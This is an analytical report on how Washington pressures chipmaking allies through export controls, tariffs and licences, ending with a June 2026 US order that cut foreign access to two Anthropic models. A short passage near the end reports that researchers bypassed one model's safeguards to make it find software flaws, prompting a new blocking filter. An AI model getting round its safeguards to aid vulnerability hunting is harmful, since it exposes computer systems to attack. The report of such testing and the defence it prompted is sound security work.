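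The fine in the headline would be at least $1 billion. BIS may charge up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so $500 million in transactions would allow a fine of $1 billion. BIS rarely imposes fines that large, but $1 billion is only about a week's profit for TSMC, which earned NT$1,718 billion (about $55 billion) in 2025. Losing American tools and service would hurt TSMC much more, and BIS could threaten that in the same proceedings.

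BIS has not announced an end to the investigation. The House committee chairman still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026, and TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding.

BIS has settled with other companies. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes one of the largest BIS penalties so far, over machines that the American toolmaker and its Korean subsidiary sent to a restricted Chinese company. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026).

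Washington may be sparing TSMC because it needs the company's fabs, but the timing doesn't prove it. Applied Materials settled more than two years after the press reported the investigation into it in November 2023, and the TSMC case is only now about that old. Washington also loses very little by keeping the case open, which gives TSMC a reason to be accommodating on other matters.

### Tariffs and the price of entry

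At first, Washington paid TSMC to build in the United States. In November 2024, the company signed for up to $6.6 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $5 billion in loans. By then it had raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $65 billion. The second Trump administration relied on tariffs instead. TSMC promised another $100 billion in March 2025, while the president was threatening to tax imported chips.

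A month later Trump announced a 32 per cent tariff on imports from Taiwan but exempted chips. The South China Morning Post noted that the report of a billion-dollar fine came at the same critical moment for relations with Taiwan.

The first tariff on chips themselves, in January 2026, was narrow. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) explains that it adds 25 per cent to the price of certain advanced AI chips but exempts those meant for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. It mainly affects chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, and those that American factories build into servers for export. Taiwan's chokepoint very likely helped shape these terms, because a tariff on chips for American data centres would have raised the cost of American AI, with few domestic fabs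 to turn to.

Washington and Taipei reached a trade agreement the next day. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in American manufacturing, and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, Taiwanese chipmakers that expand in the United States pay reduced tariffs on chips or none. While a company is building a fab there, it may import chips equal to up to two and a half times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff.

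The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly wants 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States, with tariffs of up to 100 per cent if it does not. Cheng Li-chiun, the Taiwanese vice-premier who led the negotiations, called the target impossible. Taiwan has agreed to a sum of money but not to moving a set share of its industry. Its officials also say the processes TSMC uses abroad must stay two generations behind its best at home.

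The tariff threat remains. According to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, Lutnick plans a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committed to American manufacturing. The exemptions would cost the United States only the tariff revenue it would otherwise have collected. Each fab in Arizona weakens Taiwan's bargaining position by reducing what Americans would lose in a later dispute, though this effect is harder to see in any one year.

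### Taiwan's restrictions on South Africa

Taiwan has once used chips to put pressure on another government. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the administrative capital, and had begun to treat it as a trade office. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exports of 47 chip products to South Africa would need its approval, starting 60 days later. South Africa replied that it was a critical supplier of the platinum-group metals that chipmakers use. Two days after the announcement, Taiwan suspended the plan, saying South Africa had proposed talks.

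The restrictions never took effect, so the case cannot show whether a shortage would have changed South Africa's policy. Taiwan got talks and lost almost nothing, because it sells few chips directly to South Africa. The case does show that Taiwan's government has the legal power to restrict chip exports over a political dispute and is willing to announce such restrictions. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) finds that American allies often lack equivalents of the Entity List and the FDPR but can usually control some advanced chips and equipment if they choose to.

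The same measure would be far more powerful against the United States, but also far more dangerous for Taiwan. TSMC earns roughly three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America, and its fabs depend on American tools. Above all, Taiwan buys its main weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks. Taiwanese governments have long regarded the chip industry as a reason for other countries to protect the island. Withholding chips from the United States would instead give it a grievance against Taiwan, and might encourage Beijing to think that Taiwan stood alone.

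Taiwan's restraint therefore shows that Taipei expects to lose more than the chip trade if it tries to cut off chip supplies to the United States. It is weak evidence about whether a cut-off would hurt the Americans. I-Connect007's *TSMC and South Korean Rivals Lose U.S. Fast-Track Export Privileges for China* reports that when Washington withdrew TSMC's permission to equip its Chinese plant in 2025, Taiwan's economy ministry promised only to stay in close communication with the United States and to help the company where necessary.

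### Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix were more exposed to that decision than TSMC, because they make much of their memory in China. Samsung makes a large part of its flash memory (NAND, which keeps data when the power is off) in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes ordinary working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, at a plant it agreed to buy from Intel for $9 billion in 2020.

All these plants need American machines and spare parts. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the Korean companies a one-year waiver. In 2023 it replaced the waiver with an open-ended authorisation under its Validated End-User programme. Suppliers could then ship approved American equipment to the listed plants without applying for a licence each time.

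Washington withdrew the authorisations on 29 August 2025, effective at the end of the year. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) calls the programme a "Biden-era loophole" and says the withdrawal put the companies on a par with their competitors. TSMC lost its permission too, but the government had never published it, so BIS had no public regulation to amend (Fortune, 2025).

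Four days earlier, South Korea's president had met Trump at the White House, and a month earlier his government had promised $350 billion of investment in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. That promise did not protect South Korean chipmakers' plants in China.

BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand or upgrade them. Ordinary licensing would have required a separate application for each shipment, about a thousand more applications a year by BIS's estimate. After Korean objections, Washington settled on yearly licences that cover a list of equipment with limits on quantity. The Koreans kept their plants supplied and avoided most of the paperwork, but did not recover the right to expand.

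Washington gave up little for this. American toolmakers may lose some sales, and Chinese memory makers will face weaker competition at home if the Korean plants fall behind. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the greater harm is political, because Washington is burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it wants. China's state-run Global Times has already urged Korean chipmakers to resist.

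### Permission for a year at a time

A ban does its damage once, after which the company writes off what it has lost, looks for other suppliers, and has less reason to please the government that imposed the ban. SMIC, for example, had promised to follow the Huawei rule, but Washington put it on the Entity List in December 2020, and by 2023 it was making advanced phone chips for Huawei.

A company with a yearly licence still has something to lose. Suppose American tools will add $1 billion a year (an invented figure) to a plant's earnings for ten years. A ban would cost the owner $10 billion, ignoring interest. If Washington instead renews the licence every year, it can ask for a concession worth up to $1 billion each time. An owner who expected to pay more than that every year would do better to give up the plant at once.

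Washington could have demanded all the concessions in a single bargain. But because the licence has to be renewed, Washington does not have to decide in advance what it wants, and the owner has more to lose as it spends more on the plant between renewals. Washington can also carry out the threat without an announcement by letting the licence expire. The standing authorisation was revocable too, but withdrawing it took a public decision and four months' notice.

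Companies can weaken this kind of leverage by anticipating it. A chipmaker that needs permission each year to repair its machines has good reason to build its next fab elsewhere. Washington wants the Korean companies to do this, but only if they build in the United States.

SK Hynix has tried to use that wish to its advantage. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to build two flash-memory plants in New York State for about $45 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Solidigm says it needs revenue from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for them, and wants licences to install American machines in empty space there. Its executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August.

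One of Reuters' sources said Lutnick and other officials seemed excited about the New York plants. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in late October that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade capacity. The Commerce Department has neither granted nor formally refused the licence. The company also needs a waiver from the Treasury, which is waiting for Commerce to act, and a separate Dalian licence for 2027 even to maintain the existing plant. Delay also hurts the company, because a federal tax credit for the New York project expires at the end of 2026.

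Solidigm says publicly that it has made no decision and is considering sites around the world. Its claim to need money from Dalian is also part of the bargaining, since its parent earned billions from HBM in the third quarter. Still, as of early November, an offer of $45 billion had not secured an exception to the rule against expansion.

### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

In September 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, publicly called for South Korea's HBM capacity to serve the United States and its allies, noting that two of the three companies making HBM were Korean. On 2 December BIS restricted HBM sales to China, using the advanced computing FDPR to cover memory made abroad, and did not exempt South Korea.

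The rule hurt Samsung most. Reuters had reported that Chinese customers accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, when the company was still struggling to get its newest HBM approved by Nvidia. SK Hynix lost little because Nvidia was buying most of what it could make. South Korea's trade ministry said it expected only a limited effect on Korean companies.

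The two Korean firms made most of the world's HBM, yet Seoul received neither an exemption nor compensation. The firms' market position did not visibly change the American terms, perhaps because Seoul never tried to use it as leverage. As when TSMC lost Huawei as a customer, American demand soon made up for much of the lost business, which also made it easier for the firms to comply.

The rules have since become more favourable to American sellers than to Korean ones. Under the January 2026 policy that Gibson Dunn describes, BIS reviews applications to export certain AI chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia's H200, which fits the technical limits, carries six stacks of HBM. An American company can therefore apply to sell Korean memory to China inside its own processor, while Samsung still cannot, in practice, sell the same memory separately.

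Korean companies may also be harmed by events in which they had no part. 이 describes the November 2026 rule, which could hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, as a consequence of the "Jensen Huang affair", named after Nvidia's chief executive.

### What the memory shortage has changed

The 2026 shortage has made Korean memory more valuable to American buyers, but Seoul has so far won no relaxation of the export rules. The best evidence is the dispute over Dalian, in which Kessler refused to support the expansion even though more flash memory would help American data centres.

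Dalian is only a partial test, however. SK Hynix has much less market power in flash memory than in HBM, because flash has other large suppliers, including the American firms Micron and SanDisk. Reuters also does not report any attempt to link the Dalian licence to HBM deliveries. SK Hynix could make that link quietly by moving a customer down the queue, but its American HBM customers are its best ones and have no say over the licence.

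The shortage probably protects the existing plants. If Washington let the yearly licences lapse, memory output in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian would gradually fall, and prices would rise for American buyers as well. The threat to let them lapse was more believable in 2023, when memory makers had more than they could sell.

The memory shortage also weakens the threat of tariffs. In January 2026 Lutnick told memory makers to build in America or pay a 100 per cent tariff. When memory is plentiful, a foreign supplier may have to absorb much of a tariff to keep its customers. In a shortage it can sell elsewhere, or make ordinary memory instead of HBM, so American buyers would bear most of the cost. Seoul therefore has somewhat more bargaining power on tariffs and on keeping its plants running while the shortage lasts. New fabs, some of them in the United States, will eventually end it.

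### Export rules, tariffs and protection

The export rules had the clearest effects, because they targeted a particular product or customer and companies changed their behaviour within months. Investment is much harder to attribute to American pressure, since TSMC and SK Hynix also have American customers to serve and subsidies to collect.

| What Washington obtained | Most likely cause | What else may have contributed |
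|---|---|---|
| TSMC drops Huawei (2020) | Export rules | Other customers wanted the capacity |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab (2020) | Unclear | Official requests, hopes of subsidy, American customers, Taiwan's security |
| Closer checks on TSMC's customers (2024–25) | Export rules and the investigation | Taiwan's own wish to keep chips from China's army |
| Taiwan's $250 billion investment terms (2026) | Threat of tariffs | Demand for AI chips, need for American protection |
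| No expansion of Korean plants in China (2025–26) | Export rules | Little else |
| Korean HBM withdrawn from China (2024) | Export rules | American demand |
| South Korea's $350 billion promise (2025) | Tariffs | Need for American protection |

The effect of American protection is difficult to isolate because Taiwan and South Korea needed it throughout these episodes, whether they faced an export rule or a tariff. SMIC's compliance in 2020 shows that dependence on American tools can be enough to secure compliance, and Bosch's settlement shows that BIS can reach a company far from any front line in Asia. Neither case shows how much harder Taiwan or South Korea would have bargained if they could have defended themselves alone.

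South Korea's main agreement with the United States, a joint statement of November 2025, combines trade and security. It covers the $350 billion, a lower tariff on Korean goods, and a promise that Korean chips will face terms no worse than those of any country with a comparable chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. It also contains Korean promises to spend more on defence and buy $25 billion of American weapons, and American support for South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. A Korean negotiator who wanted to use HBM to improve the chip terms would therefore have had to risk American support for the submarines as well.

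## Whether allies could resist together, and what Washington could do in return

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have mostly dealt with Washington one at a time. In 1982 four European governments defied an American export ban together, and Washington lifted it within five months.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

The Soviet Union planned to pipe gas about 3,000 miles from Siberia to Western Europe and was buying much of the equipment there. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the Soviet Union with equipment for refining and transporting oil and gas. General Electric could no longer ship $175 million worth of rotors and other parts to John Brown in Scotland, Nuovo Pignone in Italy and AEG-Kanis in West Germany, which were building the pipeline's turbines.

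On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences. One aim was to stop the French company Alsthom-Atlantique from making the rotors instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982), it was the only European licensee that could. American companies had long required licensees to promise to follow US export rules, and Washington based its claim of authority partly on those contracts. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), Washington now claims similar authority without needing such a promise.

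*Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) gives a chronology of what followed. France ordered its companies to honour their contracts. When the Texan parent of Dresser France told it to stop work on 21 compressors, the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services under a 1959 law. Britain ordered four companies to deliver, and later two more, under a 1980 act written to protect British trade from foreign laws. Italy announced that it would honour the contracts. The chronology includes no formal order from West Germany, but Chancellor Schmidt said German companies would keep their agreements, and his government guaranteed the loans that paid for their equipment.

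Dresser France held back its first shipment for three days while diplomats tried to resolve the dispute, according to a press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Three compressors sailed on 26 August. Two hours later, according to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984), the US Commerce Department cut the company off from all American goods and technology. Within two weeks the department narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment, and it imposed the narrower version on the Italian, British and German companies as they shipped. By early October the Europeans had sent only 13 machines, although AEG-Kanis alone had orders for 47 turbines.

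The Europeans had not yet found a substitute for the American rotors. The first British and Italian turbines contained General Electric rotors, presumably delivered before the ban. In the National Security Council minutes *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, says that Alsthom would probably need at least two years to replace General Electric. Washington therefore still had leverage when it gave way. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, wanted to drop the sanctions before companies found ways around them. George Shultz, the secretary of state, expected the Soviet Union to finish the pipeline anyway and did not want the sanctions still in force when it did.

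Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In his address, published by the Reagan Library (1982), he announced that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, and would tighten controls on strategic goods. In his *Diary Entry* (1982), he wrote that the agreement was more effective than the sanctions. Weinberger had called most of the deal an agreement to consider an agreement, and France denied being a party to it, according to Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of newspaper reports. The Europeans kept their pipeline contracts, so they won on the point in dispute.

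### Would it work again for chips?

| | Pipeline, 1982 | Chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American input | Rotors and designs for one large order | Light sources, tools, parts and software, needed continuously |
| Governments resisting | Britain, France, West Germany, Italy | Mainly the Netherlands, with French and EU support in words |
| What they wanted | Permission to sell, and gas | Permission to sell; later perhaps access to frontier AI |
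| American competitors | Lost orders because of the ban | Would gain from tighter limits on allied rivals |
| American legal ground | Foreign policy | National security and foreign policy |

The narrower penalty of 1982 covered only part of the business of AEG-Kanis's parent, a large electrical company. ASML makes hardly anything except chipmaking equipment, so a penalty limited to that field would cover nearly all of its business. ASML also needs a new American light source for every EUV machine, while the Europeans in 1982 could make their first deliveries from parts they already had.

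American business has changed sides too. When Washington barred Caterpillar from selling pipe-laying machines to the Soviet Union, Japan let Komatsu sell similar ones, and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the ban. The MATCH Act would restrict Dutch and Japanese toolmakers about as tightly as American ones, which suits the American companies.

The legal objections of 1982 would also carry less weight, because Washington says its national security is at stake in advanced chips. The European Community (1982) pointed out in its August protest that Washington had not invoked national security. In September, in a case about a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, a court in The Hague ruled that the United States could not rely on the protective principle unless its security or creditworthiness was at stake.

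An earlier dispute shows that unity mattered in 1982. In 1962 the United States obtained a NATO resolution against selling large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany complied and barred three steel companies from fulfilling $28 million of contracts. Britain called the resolution non-binding, Italy completed its existing contracts, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline slightly late. West Germany was on the front line of the Cold War both times, but it resisted in 1982, when three large neighbours resisted with it.

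### Defection under CoCom

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their Cold War export controls through CoCom, a committee that met in Paris from 1949 to 1994 and was not based on a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that discipline within CoCom weakened over time. Members could request exceptions, and in the 1970s they made thousands of requests a year. Washington also requested exceptions, including one for machines that probably helped the Soviet Union make more accurate missiles.

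The best-known breach concerned milling machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary had turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment. It and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, then supplied the machines. The French government excused the French sale partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

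Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to be harder to hold together. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once. Washington now negotiates with each ally separately, which gives Chinese fabs time to stock up.

Their evidence is about allies that failed to stop selling to an adversary. It suggests that allies could resist the MATCH Act together fairly easily, because each would be defending sales it wants to make, as in 1982. An embargo on the United States would be more like CoCom, because every company would have to give up sales and trust its rivals to do the same. The United States would also be a richer customer than the Soviet Union was, and much better at finding a company willing to break the embargo.

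### What the EU can do

The EU's main defence is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023). It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The procedure has five steps:

1. The European Commission examines the measure, normally for up to four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, which represents the national governments, to confirm this. The Council decides by qualified majority, normally within ten weeks.
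3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to judge whether they have failed.
4. It puts retaliatory measures to a committee of member states and may adopt them only if a qualified majority approves.
5. The measures normally take effect within three months.

A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. No single country has a veto, but a few large ones can block a decision together. If every step took the full time allowed, retaliation would begin after about 15 months. The Netherlands might have only five months to satisfy the MATCH Act, so the EU would have to start early or move much faster. The EU can prepare retaliation in response to a threat alone and apply it on the day the threat is carried out.

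The permitted measures include tariffs, limits on exports (even of goods under export control), exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment, banking and intellectual property. They may not exceed the harm to the EU. If the MATCH Act cost ASML several billion euros a year, restrictions on American services of similar value would be within that limit. A ban on exporting EUV machines would be harder to justify, since the damage to American chipmaking could be far larger than ASML's lost sales.

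The MATCH Act seems to meet the definition of coercion, since it would apply American controls if allied governments did not change their own. But the Commission and Council must also consider whether Washington has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and has tried in good faith to negotiate. The Dutch government once rejected the idea. Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, argued that the American restrictions on ASML were not directed against the Netherlands, and parliament defeated a motion by the pro-European party Volt, according to IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*. Her argument would be difficult to make about the MATCH Act, which sets deadlines for allied governments.

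*Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), an older European Union law known as the blocking statute, forbids EU companies to comply with listed foreign laws, even through a subsidiary, and lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. The 2018 list covers only American measures on Cuba and Iran. One of them resembles the de minimis rule, with a 10 per cent threshold for American goods built into foreign products. The Commission could add the chip rules if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected.

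Adding them might achieve little. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Blocking Regulation public consultation summary report* (2021), most respondents said the statute had failed to protect companies. The Commission may also allow a company to comply with the American rules if refusing would seriously damage it. Losing its light sources would give ASML a very strong case for permission, so a harsher American threat would make it easier for ASML to obey Washington without breaking EU law.

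### Why one capital takes the blame

EU law sets common rules for exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities decide on individual licences. A member state can also add goods to its own control list, as the Dutch did with immersion lithography machines. The Anti-Coercion Instrument lets the EU retaliate after Washington has put pressure on the Dutch government, but the Dutch officials under pressure still make the licensing decision.

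Each proposal to pool that power leaves a problem unsolved. Schenk favours joint licensing decisions, which would require member states to share a power they regard as part of national security. The Centre for Future Generations' compensation fund could replace ASML's lost revenue, but not its American parts. The coalition with Asian suppliers described in *Europe 2031* would have no common institution to decide on an embargo.

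Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a successor to CoCom for export controls on China, Russia and other authoritarian states. The United States would be a member, so the body could not serve as a coalition against Washington, but allies would at least negotiate together. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal body because they think it would force countries to choose openly between the United States and China. They expect that some, perhaps South Korea, would stay out and face American sanctions.

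### Could the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stay together?

| Ally | American protection | Main rivals that could gain from its restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | NATO, mainly against Russia | None for EUV; Nikon for immersion machines |
| Taiwan | Weapons and hope of help against China, but no treaty | Samsung, Intel |
| South Korea | Treaty and troops, mainly against North Korea | Micron |
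| Japan | Treaty and troops, against China and North Korea | American toolmakers |

The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, so its government can treat ASML's Chinese sales largely as a question of trade and sovereignty. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking China and about being drawn into a war. These differences make it hard for the four governments to agree on how far to push the United States, even though they all dislike its pressure.

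The allies' commercial interests only partly overlap. The MATCH Act would affect Japan's toolmakers as well as ASML, so Japan is the Netherlands' most natural partner in opposing it. South Korea and Taiwan have less reason to oppose it because it spares their existing fabs in China, and South Korea also has its own licences to negotiate. If the allies embargoed the United States, Micron would welcome the higher prices that followed a loss of Korean memory, and Intel would welcome TSMC's customers, but neither could replace the missing supply for years.

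Either Taiwan or South Korea could stop most production of American AI chips alone, because an accelerator needs both a logic die and memory. Contrary to the simple bargaining arithmetic, acting together would not double the damage. It would mainly make it safer for each ally to refuse Washington. The allies could agree not to take each other's customers or make separate deals, and Washington would have to spread its retaliation over several countries it needs.

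Chinese pressure could also divide such a coalition. China has threatened South Korea with a ban on rare earths if Korean companies use them in equipment for American military contractors. CSIS notes that in April 2026 China also combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in a single framework for supply chain security. An ally might resist Washington partly to avoid Chinese retaliation, but its neighbours might choose differently.

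For now, the United States is organising these countries. Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed up and complained about the MATCH Act on the same visit to Washington.

### Whom the companies would obey

Dresser France was American-owned, but its factory was in France, and in 1982 it eventually followed the French government's order. In the Nexperia dispute, Beijing could stop the chips whatever The Hague decided, because the company sent 70 to 80 per cent of its wafers to China for packaging and testing, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. In both cases the government of the country where the work was done prevailed. By that standard, the Dutch government controls the assembly of lithography machines in Veldhoven,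 while Washington controls the light sources in San Diego and TSMC's fabs in Arizona.

A government can enforce a ban on a sale more easily than an order to make one. Dutch customs can hold a machine at the border, so ASML would have to obey a ban on exports to the United States. An order to keep selling to China in defiance of American law would be much harder to enforce, because ASML would risk losing its supply of American parts by obeying. France could requisition Dresser's compressors because they were nearly all French-made or already finished. If a Dutch minister requisitioned an unfinished EUV machine, it would still lack a light source.

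Companies might also invite the orders they want. In the Dresser case, the US government accused the company of encouraging the French requisition that gave it an excuse to ship. ASML could welcome a Dutch order to sell to China for the same reason, if it thought Washington would accept the excuse. It would have no such reason to welcome an order to stop supplying Intel or Micron.

### Pressure outside chips

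If allies did resist together, Washington could try tariffs. On 17 January 2026 President Trump threatened eight NATO allies, including the Netherlands, with tariffs of 10 per cent from February, rising to 25 per cent by June, unless Denmark gave up Greenland. The EU had a €93 billion retaliation package in reserve, according to Invezz's *What is EU's anti-coercion instrument, and can it stop Trump on Greenland?* (2026). It had prepared the package against earlier American tariffs, under a law that works faster than the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and then suspended it. President Macron urged the EU to consider that instrument as well, which it had never used (GTP Alliance's *What the EU “Trade Bazooka” Actually Is*).

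Trump dropped the threat four days later, after meeting NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, in Davos and announcing a framework for an agreement on Greenland. The prospect of European retaliation may have worried him, but American share prices had also fallen sharply, and the framework gave him something to present as a success. The EU never had to vote on using the instrument, so nobody knows whether enough governments would have supported it.

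The episode is encouraging for allies, but a dispute over chips might well go differently. Washington was demanding an ally's territory, which almost every European government opposed, and it threatened eight countries at once. A demand about ASML's exports would be easier to tolerate and would fall on one country. Washington can also choose a single target for trade penalties. In June, Germany was facing a new American trade investigation into what it pays for medicines, even as it was joining Pax Silica.

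Financial sanctions would be more severe. The annex to the EU's blocking statute lists penalties that European companies risk under American sanctions on Iran, including the loss of American bank loans, dollar transactions and the accounts through which foreign banks do business in the United States. A chipmaker that sells mostly in dollars could not ignore such penalties. But they would also stop American customers from paying for machines and memory they need, and imposing them on close allies would give other countries a strong reason to rely less on the dollar.

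Washington could also restrict cloud services, much as it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. This would hurt American companies first, because their customers would start looking for suppliers that Washington could not cut off. The EU could retaliate by restricting American services and intellectual property under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which would not require ASML to give up any sales.

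That instrument applies only to measures affecting trade or investment, so it does not cover a threat to withdraw troops or withhold weapons. Such a threat would most frighten Taiwan, South Korea and the eastern EU countries whose votes the Netherlands might need. Only its own interests could restrain Washington. It needs bases in Japan and South Korea to deter China, and if it left Taiwan undefended, it would endanger the fabs that make nearly all its AI chips.

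## What changes when frontier AI itself is at stake

The United States and its chipmaking allies have so far quarrelled almost entirely over sales to China, where the allies stood to lose revenue. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that American controls spread this cost unevenly among the allies. But the companies could absorb the lost revenue, and the Dutch government broadly shared the American aim.

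In a bargain over frontier AI, an ally would give up the chance to build the most capable models itself and would rely on another country for a technology that its economy and armed forces might come to need. A government that accepted losing some sales might resist those terms much harder. Washington would therefore probably find it harder to get its way than the allies' compliance since 2019 suggests.

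### What each side would be risking

Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, calculate that the United States and China command 90 per cent of the world's computing power, and think that countries such as France and the United Kingdom lack the scale, capital and energy to reach the frontier alone. If they are right, an ally gives up little by promising not to build frontier models, and Washington should offer little in return. The ally's main need is access to American models.

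Washington might still value the promise. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes a worry among supporters of tight controls that a race between two countries already tempts developers to cut corners on safety, and that a race among three or four would leave even less room for testing. Taiwan and South Korea could join such a race more easily than most countries because they could keep some of the scarce chips and memory for themselves.

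Losing access to frontier AI would hurt more each year. Winter-Levy and Leicht wrote in February 2026 that a cut-off would have limited consequences for now, since few hospitals, power grids or military systems depend on frontier AI, but they expect that to change. They point out that nobody can stockpile AI as they can oil or weapons, because every query needs a working connection to the computers running the model.

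The American stake has grown too. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. Not all of that goes on data centres, but at this rate each month without new AI chips could delay as much as $60 billion of investment, leaving buildings with power connections but little equipment to install.

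Larger stakes could favour either side. In the earlier calculation, the highest risk of rupture each side would accept was the value of the disputed point divided by its loss from a rupture. Washington had the believable threat because its limit was 30/40, or 0.75, while the ally's was 30/60, or 0.5. Suppose frontier AI doubles the value of the point to 60 for both sides, and the data-centre boom doubles the American loss to 80 while the ally's stays at 60 (all these figures are invented). Washington's limit stays at 60/80, or 0.75. The ally's rises to 60/60, or 1, so it would accept any risk of rupture short of certainty.

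But if a rupture also cost the ally its access to American models, its loss might rise from 60 to 100. Its limit would fall to 0.6, and Washington would again have the believable threat. The bargain therefore depends heavily on how quickly and how badly Washington could hurt an ally by withdrawing AI, and there is one real case to learn from.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), he required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

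The US order covered only foreign nationals, but it applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for all its customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, later explained that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access to the models even though they could still legally use them. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Some accounts differ on who lost access; Casteels, for example, describes a cut-off of users abroad.

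Fable 5 was off for about 19 days, until 1 July, which Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) rounds down to two weeks. Some users got Mythos 5 back sooner. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for named organisations, which Anthropic describes as American. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to its foreign partners.

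The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In his letter four days earlier, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence terms, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time".

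The June order is good evidence of how fast the government can withdraw a model. It is weak evidence that Washington would do so to coerce an ally, because Washington was not trying to win anything from one and all the known concessions came from the company. A cut-off aimed at three countries would have fewer drawbacks for Washington than the June order, because a provider can block accounts by country far more easily than by nationality, and American customers would keep their access. Some users would get round the block through accounts in other countries.

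The government could also act with very little procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that such a letter did not require the review by other departments that a licence application gets. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used similar letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

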